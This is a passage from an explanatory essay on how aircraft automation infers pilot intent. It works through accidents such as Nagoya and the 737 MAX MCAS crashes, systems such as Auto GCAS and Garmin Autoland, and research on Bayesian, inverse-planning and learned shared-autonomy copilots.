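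The evidence about what this crew wanted was mixed. The go lever and the autopilot button were together direct commands for a go-around, and only the push and the reduced throttles pointed to a landing. A direct command normally makes inference unnecessary, but here the pilot triggered the go lever by accident. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that the lever's design had contributed to the mistake, because a pilot could trigger it while moving the throttles normally.

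An autopilot cannot reliably infer from a forward push that the pilot wants to land, because a pilot who wants to climb more gently may push the same way. This happened in an earlier incident at Moscow in 1991. Air traffic control had told the crew of an Airbus A310 to go around, and the pilot pushed forward only to reduce the nose-up angle that the autopilot was commanding. The stabiliser moved against him, as it later did against the pilot who was trying to land. The aircraft eventually pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots, and it stalled and climbed again several times before the crew recovered. Both pilots needed the autopilot to stop moving the stabiliser, and a simple disconnect does that without working out which goal the pilot has.

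Airbus had seen the problem twice before Moscow. In 1985 an A300 crew pushed against an autopilot that was holding altitude, and Airbus responded with the 15-kilogram disconnect, which did not work in the land and go-around modes. At Helsinki in 1989 a captain triggered the go levers by accident, as the first officer later did at Nagoya, and recovered after the nose had risen past 35 degrees. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", so China Airlines planned to make it when the flight control computers next needed repair, and none of them needed repair before the Nagoya accident.

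The operating manual described the override as protection against a misbehaving autopilot, but it also cautioned that pushing against the autopilot in these two modes could lead to a dangerous stabiliser position. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is misbehaving could take the description of the override as permission to push against the autopilot even in these modes.

Afterwards the French authorities made the modification mandatory and gave airlines 24 months to fit it. The FAA gave American operators 60 days. The modification would probably have prevented the accident, since the first officer was well above 400 feet when he began pushing, but it did not cover flight below 400 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode.

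The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also asked for a direct warning. The A300 made a sound when the stabiliser was moving, but not when the autopilot was moving it. Engineers had planned for the sound to cover automatic flight too, but removed that function during development. The commission also thought training could prepare crews only so well for such emergencies, and asked Airbus to reconsider the design in light of how people think under stress.

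A milder version of the problem had occurred seven months before Nagoya, on an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti. As the aircraft neared the runway, its automatic flight system started a go-around that the pilot did not want, so he held the throttles back by hand and landed. One lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries. Holding the throttles back was strong evidence that the pilot wanted to land, but it affected the thrust only while he kept hold of them.

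### MCAS and the pilot who reacts in time

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS acted only when the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold.

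The pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS would then act again after five seconds if the measured angle of attack was still high. This was reasonable when the reading was correct, because an aircraft close to stalling needs its nose lowered. But if a faulty sensor kept the reading high, each correction by the pilot led to another nose-down movement. The FAA (2020) found that a trim input of any length reset the system, and that every MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Several commands together could therefore move it too far for the crew to counter with the elevator.

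On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Soon after take-off from Jakarta, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time, but towards the end they only partly reversed the movement. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

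On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was already out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Half a minute before the crash, the trim motor was working again. The flight recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs and, five seconds later, another nose-down movement. All 157 people on board died.

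More than twenty corrections in a row look like overwhelming evidence that the pilots did not want the nose down. An example with invented figures illustrates how quickly software could have recognised this. If one false alarm occurs for every 999 genuine ones, and pilots trim against 90 per cent of false movements but only 10 per cent of genuine ones, each correction multiplies the odds of a false alarm by nine. The probability of a false alarm is then about 42 per cent after three corrections and 87 per cent after four.

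The calculation overstates the evidence by treating each correction as independent. A pilot who misreads a real stall may trim the wrong way every time, so his tenth correction adds little to the evidence from his first. Stopping MCAS as soon as the pilot opposed it would also have removed protection from a confused pilot who needed it. Even so, the original design took no account of repeated corrections, and a pilot's twentieth had the same effect as his first.

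Boeing's safety assessment used a different model of the pilot. Its engineers assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They also assumed that the pilot would immediately trim away the extra force and that the crew would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Based on them, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

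Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts warned that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the airline crews had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several that appeared at about the same time. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training had mentioned MCAS.

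Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but both the Lion Air 610 crew and the crew who had flown the same aircraft the evening before took about eight. These figures come from Indonesia's final report on the accident, as covered in NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The earlier crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem well enough to halt MCAS, ThePrint reported. The Ethiopian captain began to trim about three seconds after the first nose-down movement ended, or roughly twelve seconds after it began.

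The Lion Air crews took eight seconds to oppose the movement, and one of them took 220 seconds to stop it from recurring. The difference between these two tasks matters more than the five-second error in Boeing's assumption, because a crew that trimmed within the assumed three seconds every time would still have had to keep doing it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators as concluding that the assumptions about crew response, coupled with the repeated activations, "turned out to be incorrect".

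The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019, based on the preliminary accident reports. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to redo any assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for every alert the failure could produce. It asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem, and to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it called for diagnostic tools that would show a crew which action to take first when many alerts appear together. This is close to one of the original purposes of the Pilot's Associate, though such a tool can rank failures without inferring what the pilot wants.

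The redesigned MCAS depends much less on the pilot. According to the FAA, it compares both sensors, acts only once for each period of high angle of attack, and stops moving the stabiliser while the crew still have enough elevator to control the aircraft. During the review, engineers found another, extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required a quick response from the pilot, and Boeing added a monitor to shut off the faulty commands. The FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how promptly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. Removing the assumed response time from the safety case was better than raising it from three seconds to eight or twelve, because a time that is long enough for three crews may be too short for a fourth.

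### Ground-collision avoidance that waits

An automatic system can't always leave the response to the pilot, who may be unconscious. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot has often lost consciousness or become disoriented while manoeuvring at low altitude. More training had not solved the problem, and in autumn 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

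Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Airforce Technology, the pull is nominally 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and the pilot can stop the recovery at any time. As described, the system does not measure the pilot's condition, so it gives the same help whether the pilot is unconscious or staring at a target.

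Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would keep interrupting attacks and low-level flying. A system would have to infer the pilot's goal to tell a deliberate dive from an accidental one. Auto GCAS mostly avoids having to infer the goal by waiting to act until a pilot who intended to recover would almost certainly have started already.

For example, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 380 feet every second. If it spends one second rolling upright and then pulls out at 5 g, it loses about 380 feet in the roll and roughly 600 feet in the pull. The automatic recovery therefore has to start about 1,000 feet above flat ground, plus the engineers' safety margin. If the aircraft is at 3,000 feet, the system can wait about five seconds before acting, ignoring that margin.

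A pilot who rolled upright just as quickly but pulled a milder 3 g would need about 1,550 feet and would have to begin a second and a half before the automatic recovery. As long as pilots leave themselves that much room, they start recovering first and the system never interrupts them. If the dive continues past that point, the pilot most likely can't recover or doesn't know that he needs to.

The priorities behind this timing are unusual for a safety device. An online guide to such systems, the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, ranks three requirements:

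1. Do no harm. The system must not make the pilot's situation worse.
2. Do not interfere. It must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The guide ranks preventing the crash last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. An unwanted pull-up can also disorient a pilot who was flying safely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The system's engineers developed their criteria for a nuisance with the help of an earlier recovery system that pilots had to activate themselves, which let them base the timing on pilots' behaviour.

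Under this ranking, the second rule favours doing nothing when the system can't be sure that a crash is coming, and sometimes that will be the wrong choice. Waiting until the last moment also leaves little room for error in the terrain map or in the estimate of how sharply the aircraft can pull up. The system must also distinguish a landing from a crash, so it needs at least one clue about what the pilot intends, and lowered landing gear is the obvious candidate.

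After the first F-16s, the Air Force extended the system to other aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests on the F-35 finished in 2018, fielding was planned from June 2019, and older Block 30 F-16s were to follow in 2020. The company and the government also developed a companion system to prevent midair collisions. The F-35 programme office forecast that Auto GCAS would prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. Counting actual saves requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, which is easier for Auto GCAS than it would be for a system that stepped in early, because Auto GCAS activates late.

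### Autoland and two conscious pilots

Auto GCAS can wait because the time left before the aircraft would hit the ground determines when it must act. If a pilot loses consciousness at 23,000 feet with the autopilot on, nothing else may go wrong for an hour, so a system meant to rescue him has to infer from his behaviour or from cabin conditions that he needs help. Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019 for this situation, can take over, fly to an airport and land without a pilot.

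Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (ABC News, 2025) reported the FAA's first statement, which said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency autoland system "was activated". Early news reports said the pilot was incapacitated.

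According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the King Air's cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the crew put on their oxygen masks. Neither pilot was incapacitated. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) reports that Garmin's emergency descent mode, which takes the aircraft down to thicker air, then activated automatically, and that the pilots then allowed Autoland to take over.

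The trigger was therefore the air pressure in the cabin. *Autoland in Practice*, by the flight training school Bristol.gs, says that the sequence in a King Air 200 starts when the cabin altitude reaches about 10,000 feet, meaning that the air inside is as thin as it would be at that height. Thin air can incapacitate a crew, so it is a good reason to expect trouble soon, but this crew's masks had dealt with that cause. Inferring incapacitation from a possible cause is the same kind of mistake that Rouse and Hammer warned about when they said that software should not detect a low-thrust landing from an engine fault.

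The pilots could have taken back control but chose to leave the system on. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator called this a "conservative judgment". Meanwhile, the aircraft was sending false automated messages that its pilot was incapacitated.

This false positive did little harm. Fire crews met the aircraft, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that both pilots had left it on their own and that nobody received medical treatment. Another false positive could do more harm. Controllers who believe that nobody on board is conscious will clear other traffic out of the way and stop expecting answers. If the pilots then decide to fly the aircraft themselves, the controllers' plan will be wrong.

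The account of the event changed in the following days. The operator issued its explanation on 22 December, and Gate Checked corrected its story the next day. These reports rely mainly on statements by the operator and Garmin, which both have an interest in how people see the landing, so the order of events is less certain than at Nagoya or on the Lion Air flight, where investigators had flight recorders.

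The crew's decision to do nothing made it hard to detect whether they were conscious. Two pilots in oxygen masks who leave the controls alone and don't speak on the radio give the aircraft much the same evidence as two unconscious ones. A better cabin-pressure threshold would not distinguish the two cases, but a button could let a crew confirm that they were well and wanted Autoland to continue, provided that pressing it did not also switch the system off.

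## Probabilistic and learned inference of pilot intent, 2010 to 2026

The cabin-pressure trigger in the King Air was a fixed rule. Most research on pilot intent since 2010 has replaced such rules with probabilities that software can update as evidence comes in. The probabilities come from a model of how people plan, from recordings of what they do, or from both.

### Three explanations for a raised landing gear

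Suppose a pilot on approach raises the landing gear. The rule-based graph of the Pilot's Associate had to settle on one plan to explain the lever movement. A probabilistic program can keep several explanations and give each a number. Say it starts with a probability of 0.70 that he is going around, 0.25 that he is trying again to lock the wheels, and 0.05 that he has decided to land with the gear up. Statisticians call these starting values priors. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

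The throttle then stays back. A pilot who goes around nearly always pushes it forward, so it might stay back in 5 per cent of go-arounds, 80 per cent of retries and 60 per cent of gear-up landings. These figures, called likelihoods, don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because each describes a different group of pilots. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their total (here 0.265) so that the new probabilities add up to one.

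| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of throttle staying back | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Another try at locking | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| Gear-up landing | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.11 |

One observation has made the retry the leading explanation, but the priors matter as much as the evidence. If the program had started with priors of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the same throttle position would have left the go-around ahead at 0.56, and changing the order would have required more evidence, such as an unlocked wheel.

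The rule divides probability only among the explanations on the list, so if the pilot knocked the lever by accident, the program will still assign a 75 per cent probability to a retry. A designer can add "something else" to the list, but then has to guess how a pilot who is doing something else would use the throttle.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Let p be the probability that the pilot has a certain goal. Let B be the benefit of acting if he has it, and C the cost of acting if he doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

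p > C / (B + C)

Eric Horvitz, who had helped build NASA's probabilistic prototype in the 1980s, worked out a threshold of this kind for office software in 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting when the user has the goal, and acting or not acting when the user doesn't. B and C are the differences between those values. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

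An associate might show the gear position and hydraulic pressure to the pilot with the raised gear. Suppose this page is worth 3 points to him if he is retrying the gear and minus 1 point if he isn't. Showing it is then worthwhile when the probability that he is retrying exceeds 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, so a probability of 0.75 easily justifies the change.

Suppose the associate could also move the gear lever down as the next step of the retry. That might be worth 10 points if it is what the pilot wants. If he is going around, lowering the wheels would add drag just as he needs to climb, which might lose 90 points. The threshold is then 0.90, so a probability of 0.75 is not enough. Silencing the warning that the wheels are up would need an even higher probability. If a wrongly silenced warning is 99 times as bad as an unwanted one, the threshold is 0.99, and the probability of a gear-up landing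 is only 0.11.

The software can also ask the pilot. LookOut chose between waiting, asking and acting, and the same arithmetic can be used to decide when to ask. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 2 points for taking the pilot's attention, whatever he answers. For the gear lever, acting at a probability of 0.75 loses 15 points on average, doing nothing scores zero, and asking gains 5.5. For the display, acting gains 2 points and asking gains only 0.25, so it is better to change the page without asking and occasionally be wrong. The penalty depends on the situation. It might be 2 points on a calm approach, but a question asked when a missile is four seconds away could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

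Horvitz also advised that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is less sure. If LookOut could not identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week instead of guessing an hour. In the cockpit, a page showing gear position and hydraulic pressure is useful for both a retry and a gear-up landing. Their probabilities add up to about 0.87, so the page is more likely to be useful than either plan is to be the one the pilot has chosen.

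### Working backwards from a plan to its purpose

Inferring a pilot's goal with Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, meaning the probability of each action given each goal. Nobody has counted how often pilots leave the throttle back across the many situations they face, so inverse planning calculates the likelihoods. It assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, works out what a pilot with each goal would probably do, and compares that with what the pilot did.

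For example, someone planning a drone's route can send it through bad weather in 10 minutes or around the weather in 14. If he cares only about time, the detour is 4 minutes worse. If he wants to avoid weather and counts the storm as 8 extra minutes, the detour is 4 minutes better. Models of this kind usually include a number, β, for how consistently people pick the better option. In a common version, the odds of choosing the better of two options are e raised to the power of β times the difference in value, measured here in minutes. With β at 0.5, 88 per cent of planners who want to avoid weather take the detour, against 12 per cent of those who want to save time. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, someone who takes the detour is then 88 per cent likely to be avoiding weather. If β is assumed to be 0.1 instead, the same choice makes that goal only 60 per cent likely.

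*Measuring trainee intent using low-cost, high-impact cognitive models* (Bruni, Schurr and colleagues, 2011) tested inverse planning on people who planned drone missions on a computer. Forty-two students, only six of whom had any military experience, each completed 18 scenarios, assigning two drones to 10 or 20 targets within three or six minutes. In interviews afterwards, the students described 14 priorities, and the model included the three most prominent: using the closest targets, staying covert where necessary, and avoiding weather.

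Bruni and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 more students to test whether the model could infer priorities. The students rated the importance of each priority after every scenario. The overall correlation between their ratings and the model's inferences was 0.315 at best, so the model accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was highest for covertness, at 0.562. With another eight students, the team tested whether the model could predict what a planner would do next. The correlation between its predictions and the judgement of two human observers was 0.577, or about a third of the variation.

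Bruni and colleagues call both results reasonable, which overstates the first, though people may not rate their own priorities accurately, so some of the disagreement could come from the ratings. The team also tried five values of β on the test data and reported the best, which makes the model look slightly better than it is. The best value was 0.5 for inferring priorities and 1.5 for predicting actions. If β measured only how consistent people are, two similar groups of students doing the same job should have had similar values, so it was probably also compensating for other faults in the model.

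The model also assumed that a planner kept one goal throughout a scenario. Schneider instead had drone operators rank their priorities repeatedly as a simulated mission changed, then used an existing ranking algorithm to estimate the order. He calls the algorithm's accuracy "heuristically acceptable". One argument for ranking priorities is that an operator can read the list and correct it. Schneider criticizes earlier associate systems for keeping their model of intent in a graph that neither the operator nor other software could inspect.

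In Munich, Künzel and Schulte proposed a related method, plan recognition as planning, for helicopter crews who also direct drones. Older systems compared the crew's actions with a stored library of plans. Their system would store only the possible goals, the available actions and their effects, and a planning program would build the plans when needed.

Suppose the crew might be heading for a landing site or for an area they want to reconnoitre. For each goal, the program calculates the quickest route from where the flight began and the quickest route that includes the path the crew have flown. If that path adds one minute to the trip to the landing site but nine minutes to the trip to the reconnaissance area, the probability that they are heading for the landing site is about 98 per cent, with β at 0.5 per minute and equal priors.

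This approach can handle a crew who abandon their plan. If they divert because of smoke, the program can infer their intent without a prewritten smoke-diversion plan, as long as the nearest airport is on its list of goals. It needs a lot of computing, because the program has to plan for every goal again whenever the crew do something new. Künzel and Schulte used partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for planning when both the current situation and the effects of actions are uncertain. This is more realistic for a helicopter near an enemy, but it adds to the computing because such problems are notoriously slow to solve. Their 2023 paper presents a first concept and leaves experiments for later work.

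### Learning from recorded cockpits

The European project A-PiMod (Applying Pilot Models for Safer Aircraft) took its probabilities from recordings of airline pilots. Its engineers wanted to replace conventional automation with a "virtual crew member" that tracked the pilots' intentions, workload and situational awareness. They cited the Nagoya accident as an example of conflict between what a crew intends and what the automation is set to do.

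The project's intent module used a hidden Markov model, which infers the pilot's task from his button presses and lever movements. The model requires the probability that each task follows each other task and the probability that each task produces each action. To estimate these, the engineers recorded six professional crews flying descents and approaches in an Airbus-style simulator in Braunschweig. An expert marked which task the pilots were doing at each moment in the recordings, and the engineers counted how often each transition and action occurred.

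There were so few recordings that some possible sequences never appeared in them, and a plain count would give those sequences a probability of zero. The engineers therefore used Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one to every count. For example, if a task has eight possible next tasks and was followed by another task ten times, but never by a change of heading, smoothing raises the probability of a change of heading from zero to 1/18.

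The model misidentified the task at only 0.69 per cent of the points in the test recordings, or 0.39 per cent when the engineers excluded periods in which the pilots were just monitoring. These results are far better than those for drone planners, but the problem was much easier. The eight tasks included "set flaps", "change heading" and "change altitude", and a pilot who moves the flap lever is almost by definition setting the flaps. The engineers attributed the result to the predictable link between tasks and actions. One scenario required the crews to fly a go-around, but the eight tasks did not include "go-around". The model could therefore recognise the steps of a go-around but not that the crew had given up the landing, which is what an associate most needs to infer.

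The test set was also small, with only two of the eight usable recordings, each from a scenario of about 15 minutes. The engineers designed the module to receive data 20 times a second, so two recordings would contain about 36,000 points at that rate. But successive points are nearly identical, so the amount of independent evidence is closer to the number of separate tasks the pilots carried out. The engineers planned to add more complex tasks and eye tracking, which they expected could make the model less accurate but more useful.

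A more recent method needs no training data. *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025) starts from a standard sequence of button presses for each of five tasks, such as avoiding severe weather or landing in low visibility. The engineers drew up the sequences by breaking each task into steps, and checked them against simulator logs and with senior pilots. The software compares the buttons a pilot has pressed with each sequence and calculates three scores, which roughly measure whether the pilot pressed the right buttons, whether they were pressed in the right order, and how much of the sequence the pilot covered. The software ignores the time between presses.

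Separate scores help with the old problem that pilots change the order of steps for good reasons. Someone who presses all the right buttons but swaps two loses points only for the order. The scores also let an engineer see why the software chose a task. Ten graduate students tested the method on a screen with 46 simulated cockpit buttons. They followed part of a sequence, inserted unrelated presses at random, or did the steps in an unusual but logical order. *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* reports highly accurate recognition. But the screen told the students which task to perform, so the software only had to work out which of five known lists someone was following. A pilot doing something else will still be closer to one of the five than to the others.

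Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* describes VIPR (Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent), a prototype for fighter pilots that the laboratory had spent three years developing by 2024. One neural network encodes the pilot's observations, beliefs and decisions, another predicts what enemy aircraft will do, and a third lets VIPR handle a changing number of aircraft and switch between tasks. VIPR is meant to warn the pilot if he seems unaware of a threat, and it can also take over the flying to save his life.

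An associate should model the pilot's beliefs, because a pilot who turns the wrong way may have information the aircraft lacks or may have missed something it has detected. But such a model is the hardest kind to check, since beliefs leave even less trace than intentions. When the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published its account of VIPR, it was still preparing a formal evaluation. Former pilots on the team had enjoyed the simulation. The project's co-leader, who is not a pilot, said he survived for perhaps eight seconds on his own but could win with VIPR. This improvement doesn't show that the inference works, because VIPR can also fly the aircraft and command other aircraft.

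### Learning to share the controls

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine did without an explicit list of goals. They trained a neural network, called the copilot, to correct a person's control inputs directly. It learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward or penalty for the result.

Their main test was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot received the craft's position and motion and the player's key presses, but not the location of the flags, which only the player could see. It lost points for speed and tilt, lost many more for crashing, and gained many for landing in the right place. To earn those points, it had to learn to use the key presses as a clue to the landing site.

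At each moment the network estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The copilot then carries out the action closest to the player's own among those that aren't much worse than the best. A setting called α determines how much worse an action may be. Suppose the worst action is worth 0 points, the best is worth 10, and α is 0.6. The copilot allows any action worth at least 4. If the player chooses an action worth 7, the copilot carries it out. If the player chooses one worth 2, the copilot substitutes the closest allowed action. With α at 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates best, and with α at 1 it always carries out the player's choice.

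Reddy and colleagues first tested their copilot with simulated pilots. One pilot, which flew well but reacted slowly, landed successfully 15 per cent of the time and crashed 75 per cent of the time when flying alone. With the copilot, it landed successfully 29 per cent of the time and crashed 19 per cent. The copilot alone reached the right place in fewer than 3 per cent of attempts, because it had no information about where that was.

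The copilot had learned a pilot model, although nobody had written one into it. Another simulated pilot used only the side thrusters to steer towards the landing site and ignored gravity. This pilot landed 46 times in 100 with a copilot trained with it, but never with a copilot trained with the slow pilot. An assistant can therefore work well for the people it learned from and fail with someone who uses the controls differently.

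Twelve people then each played the game 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot's help. The human-copilot teams both landed and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Players liked being saved from crashes, but found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and felt it steadied the craft too much when they wanted to descend.

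Four people also flew a real quadrotor indoors. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person wanted to see. Here Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 when the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot flew only when the person let go. The participants turned the camera towards the object, released the keys and let the copilot land. This worked well, though the team calls the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal. The method was closer to handing over control than to inferring intent, because releasing the keys was a clear signal.

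In the simulations, a copilot that inferred the landing site by Bayes' rule did better than a network that had to discover everything from the raw key presses. This comparison assumed that the possible sites were known and that a roughly correct model of the pilot was available.

The same approach has since worked with more people and a physical drone. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) reports that an assistant trained on simulated users helped 28 people land a drone on one of several platforms. The assistant inferred which platform they wanted from their control inputs, and successful landings rose from 51.4 to 98.2 per cent. But everyone wanted to land, so the assistant could only be wrong about which platform they had chosen.

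Other engineers concluded that an assistant could often help without inferring the goal. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), the copilot learns to add corrections to the pilot's inputs. It is rewarded for general aims such as not crashing, while only the simulated pilots are rewarded for reaching the goal. *AvE* (2020) rewards the assistant for keeping the lander easy to control, on the reasoning that stability helps wherever the player wants to land. This also led to more successful landings in simulation.

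These methods resemble collision avoidance more than a pilot's associate. They can keep a clumsy pilot in the air, but they can't choose which map to display, because that depends on where the pilot is going. They also require a general standard of what is good for every pilot, and pilots occasionally want to do things that look bad by that standard, such as flying slowly close to the ground.

In robotics, both lines of work continue. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes ARAS, which updates a Bayesian estimate of the user's goal at every step and raised the success rate from 86 per cent under manual control to 92.8 per cent. *SAPS* (2026) combines the person's commands directly with the actions of a pretrained robot-control network, without inferring intent. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real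 Shared Autonomy* (2026) identifies the choice of simulated pilot as a central difficulty in training a copilot. It uses a simulated pilot that imitates the most similar moments in recordings of real people, so that the copilot doesn't learn to correct errors that people don't make.

### Eyes, voices and language models

Eye trackers, which the engineers of the 1980s could only plan for, are now cheap enough to attach to an ordinary monitor. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) used one in an experiment where 20 people steered a robot with a game controller to retrieve objects. The software adjusts its help gradually from the beginning of the task and responds if the person changes his mind. The experiment compared it with other methods, including one that changes the balance of control according to how close the robot is to its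 goal. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, combined an eye tracker with decision support for people who controlled simulated drones.

Gaze is good evidence when someone is choosing between a few objects, because people usually look at what they are about to pick up. It is harder to interpret in an aircraft, where pilots look at the runway they want to reach but also at the mountain they want to avoid and the gauge that worries them. The same glance can be evidence for opposite goals, so the software also needs information about the situation to interpret it.

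Radio calls are useful evidence of intent because the pilots making them are trying to be understood. At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their intentions to each other. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes software that assigns each aircraft's latest radio call one of a small set of intent labels, then uses the label to help predict where that aircraft is going. Adding the labels improved the predictions. The set includes "insufficient information" and "other intent", so the software doesn't have to infer a specific plan from every call. The software infers the intent of pilots of other aircraft, but an associate could interpret its own pilot's calls in the same way.

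Language models can deal with wording that no engineer anticipated, and some cockpit projects now use them. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language model that adapts its guidance to the pilot's mental state, with both novices and experts. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a language model handles emergencies in a simulated cockpit on instructions from the pilot who is flying, so it has little need to infer what he wants. A more capable model may well be better at guessing a pilot's purpose from context, but any observer can learn only a limited amount from his actions.

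### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that limit mathematically. They model a person as a reward function, which measures how much he wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, including all his mistakes and biases. An observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

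Four different explanations predict every action of a pilot who always raises and lowers the gear again when a wheel fails to lock. The most natural is that he is competent and wants to land safely. He could also want to crash but be so incompetent that he always does the opposite of what would achieve it. He could want nothing and raise the gear by habit, or he could value each lever movement for its own sake.

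The proof is that, for any behaviour, one can define a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. Observing more flights doesn't help identify what the pilot wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts, the usual scientific practice known as Occam's razor, makes it harder to infer what a pilot wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Once a program contains the pilot's behaviour, adding "and he wants nothing" or "and he wants to do exactly this" takes only a few more lines. A sensible description takes many more, because it has to specify what he values and how far he falls short of it. The description of a pilot who wants to crash and always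 fails is about as simple as that of a pilot who wants to land and succeeds, because adding two minus signs turns either into the other.

The results about the strange explanations hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short, but the claim that the sensible explanation must be longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

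People nevertheless routinely infer each other's goals, and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that pilots generally want to survive and are reasonably good at flying.

Every method that works in practice contains assumptions of this kind. In the landing-gear example, they are in the list of three goals and the likelihoods, which are based on the assumption that a pilot who wants to climb will push the throttle forward. Inverse planning puts them into β. The A-PiMod engineers relied on an expert to label each task, and the 2025 sequence method relies on what senior pilots consider normal. Reddy and colleagues gave their copilot a reward that included a signal for success. The inferences can still have value, since pilots do want to survive.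 But the assumptions are most likely to fail when a pilot is confused, exhausted or wrong about his situation, which is when an associate would be most useful.

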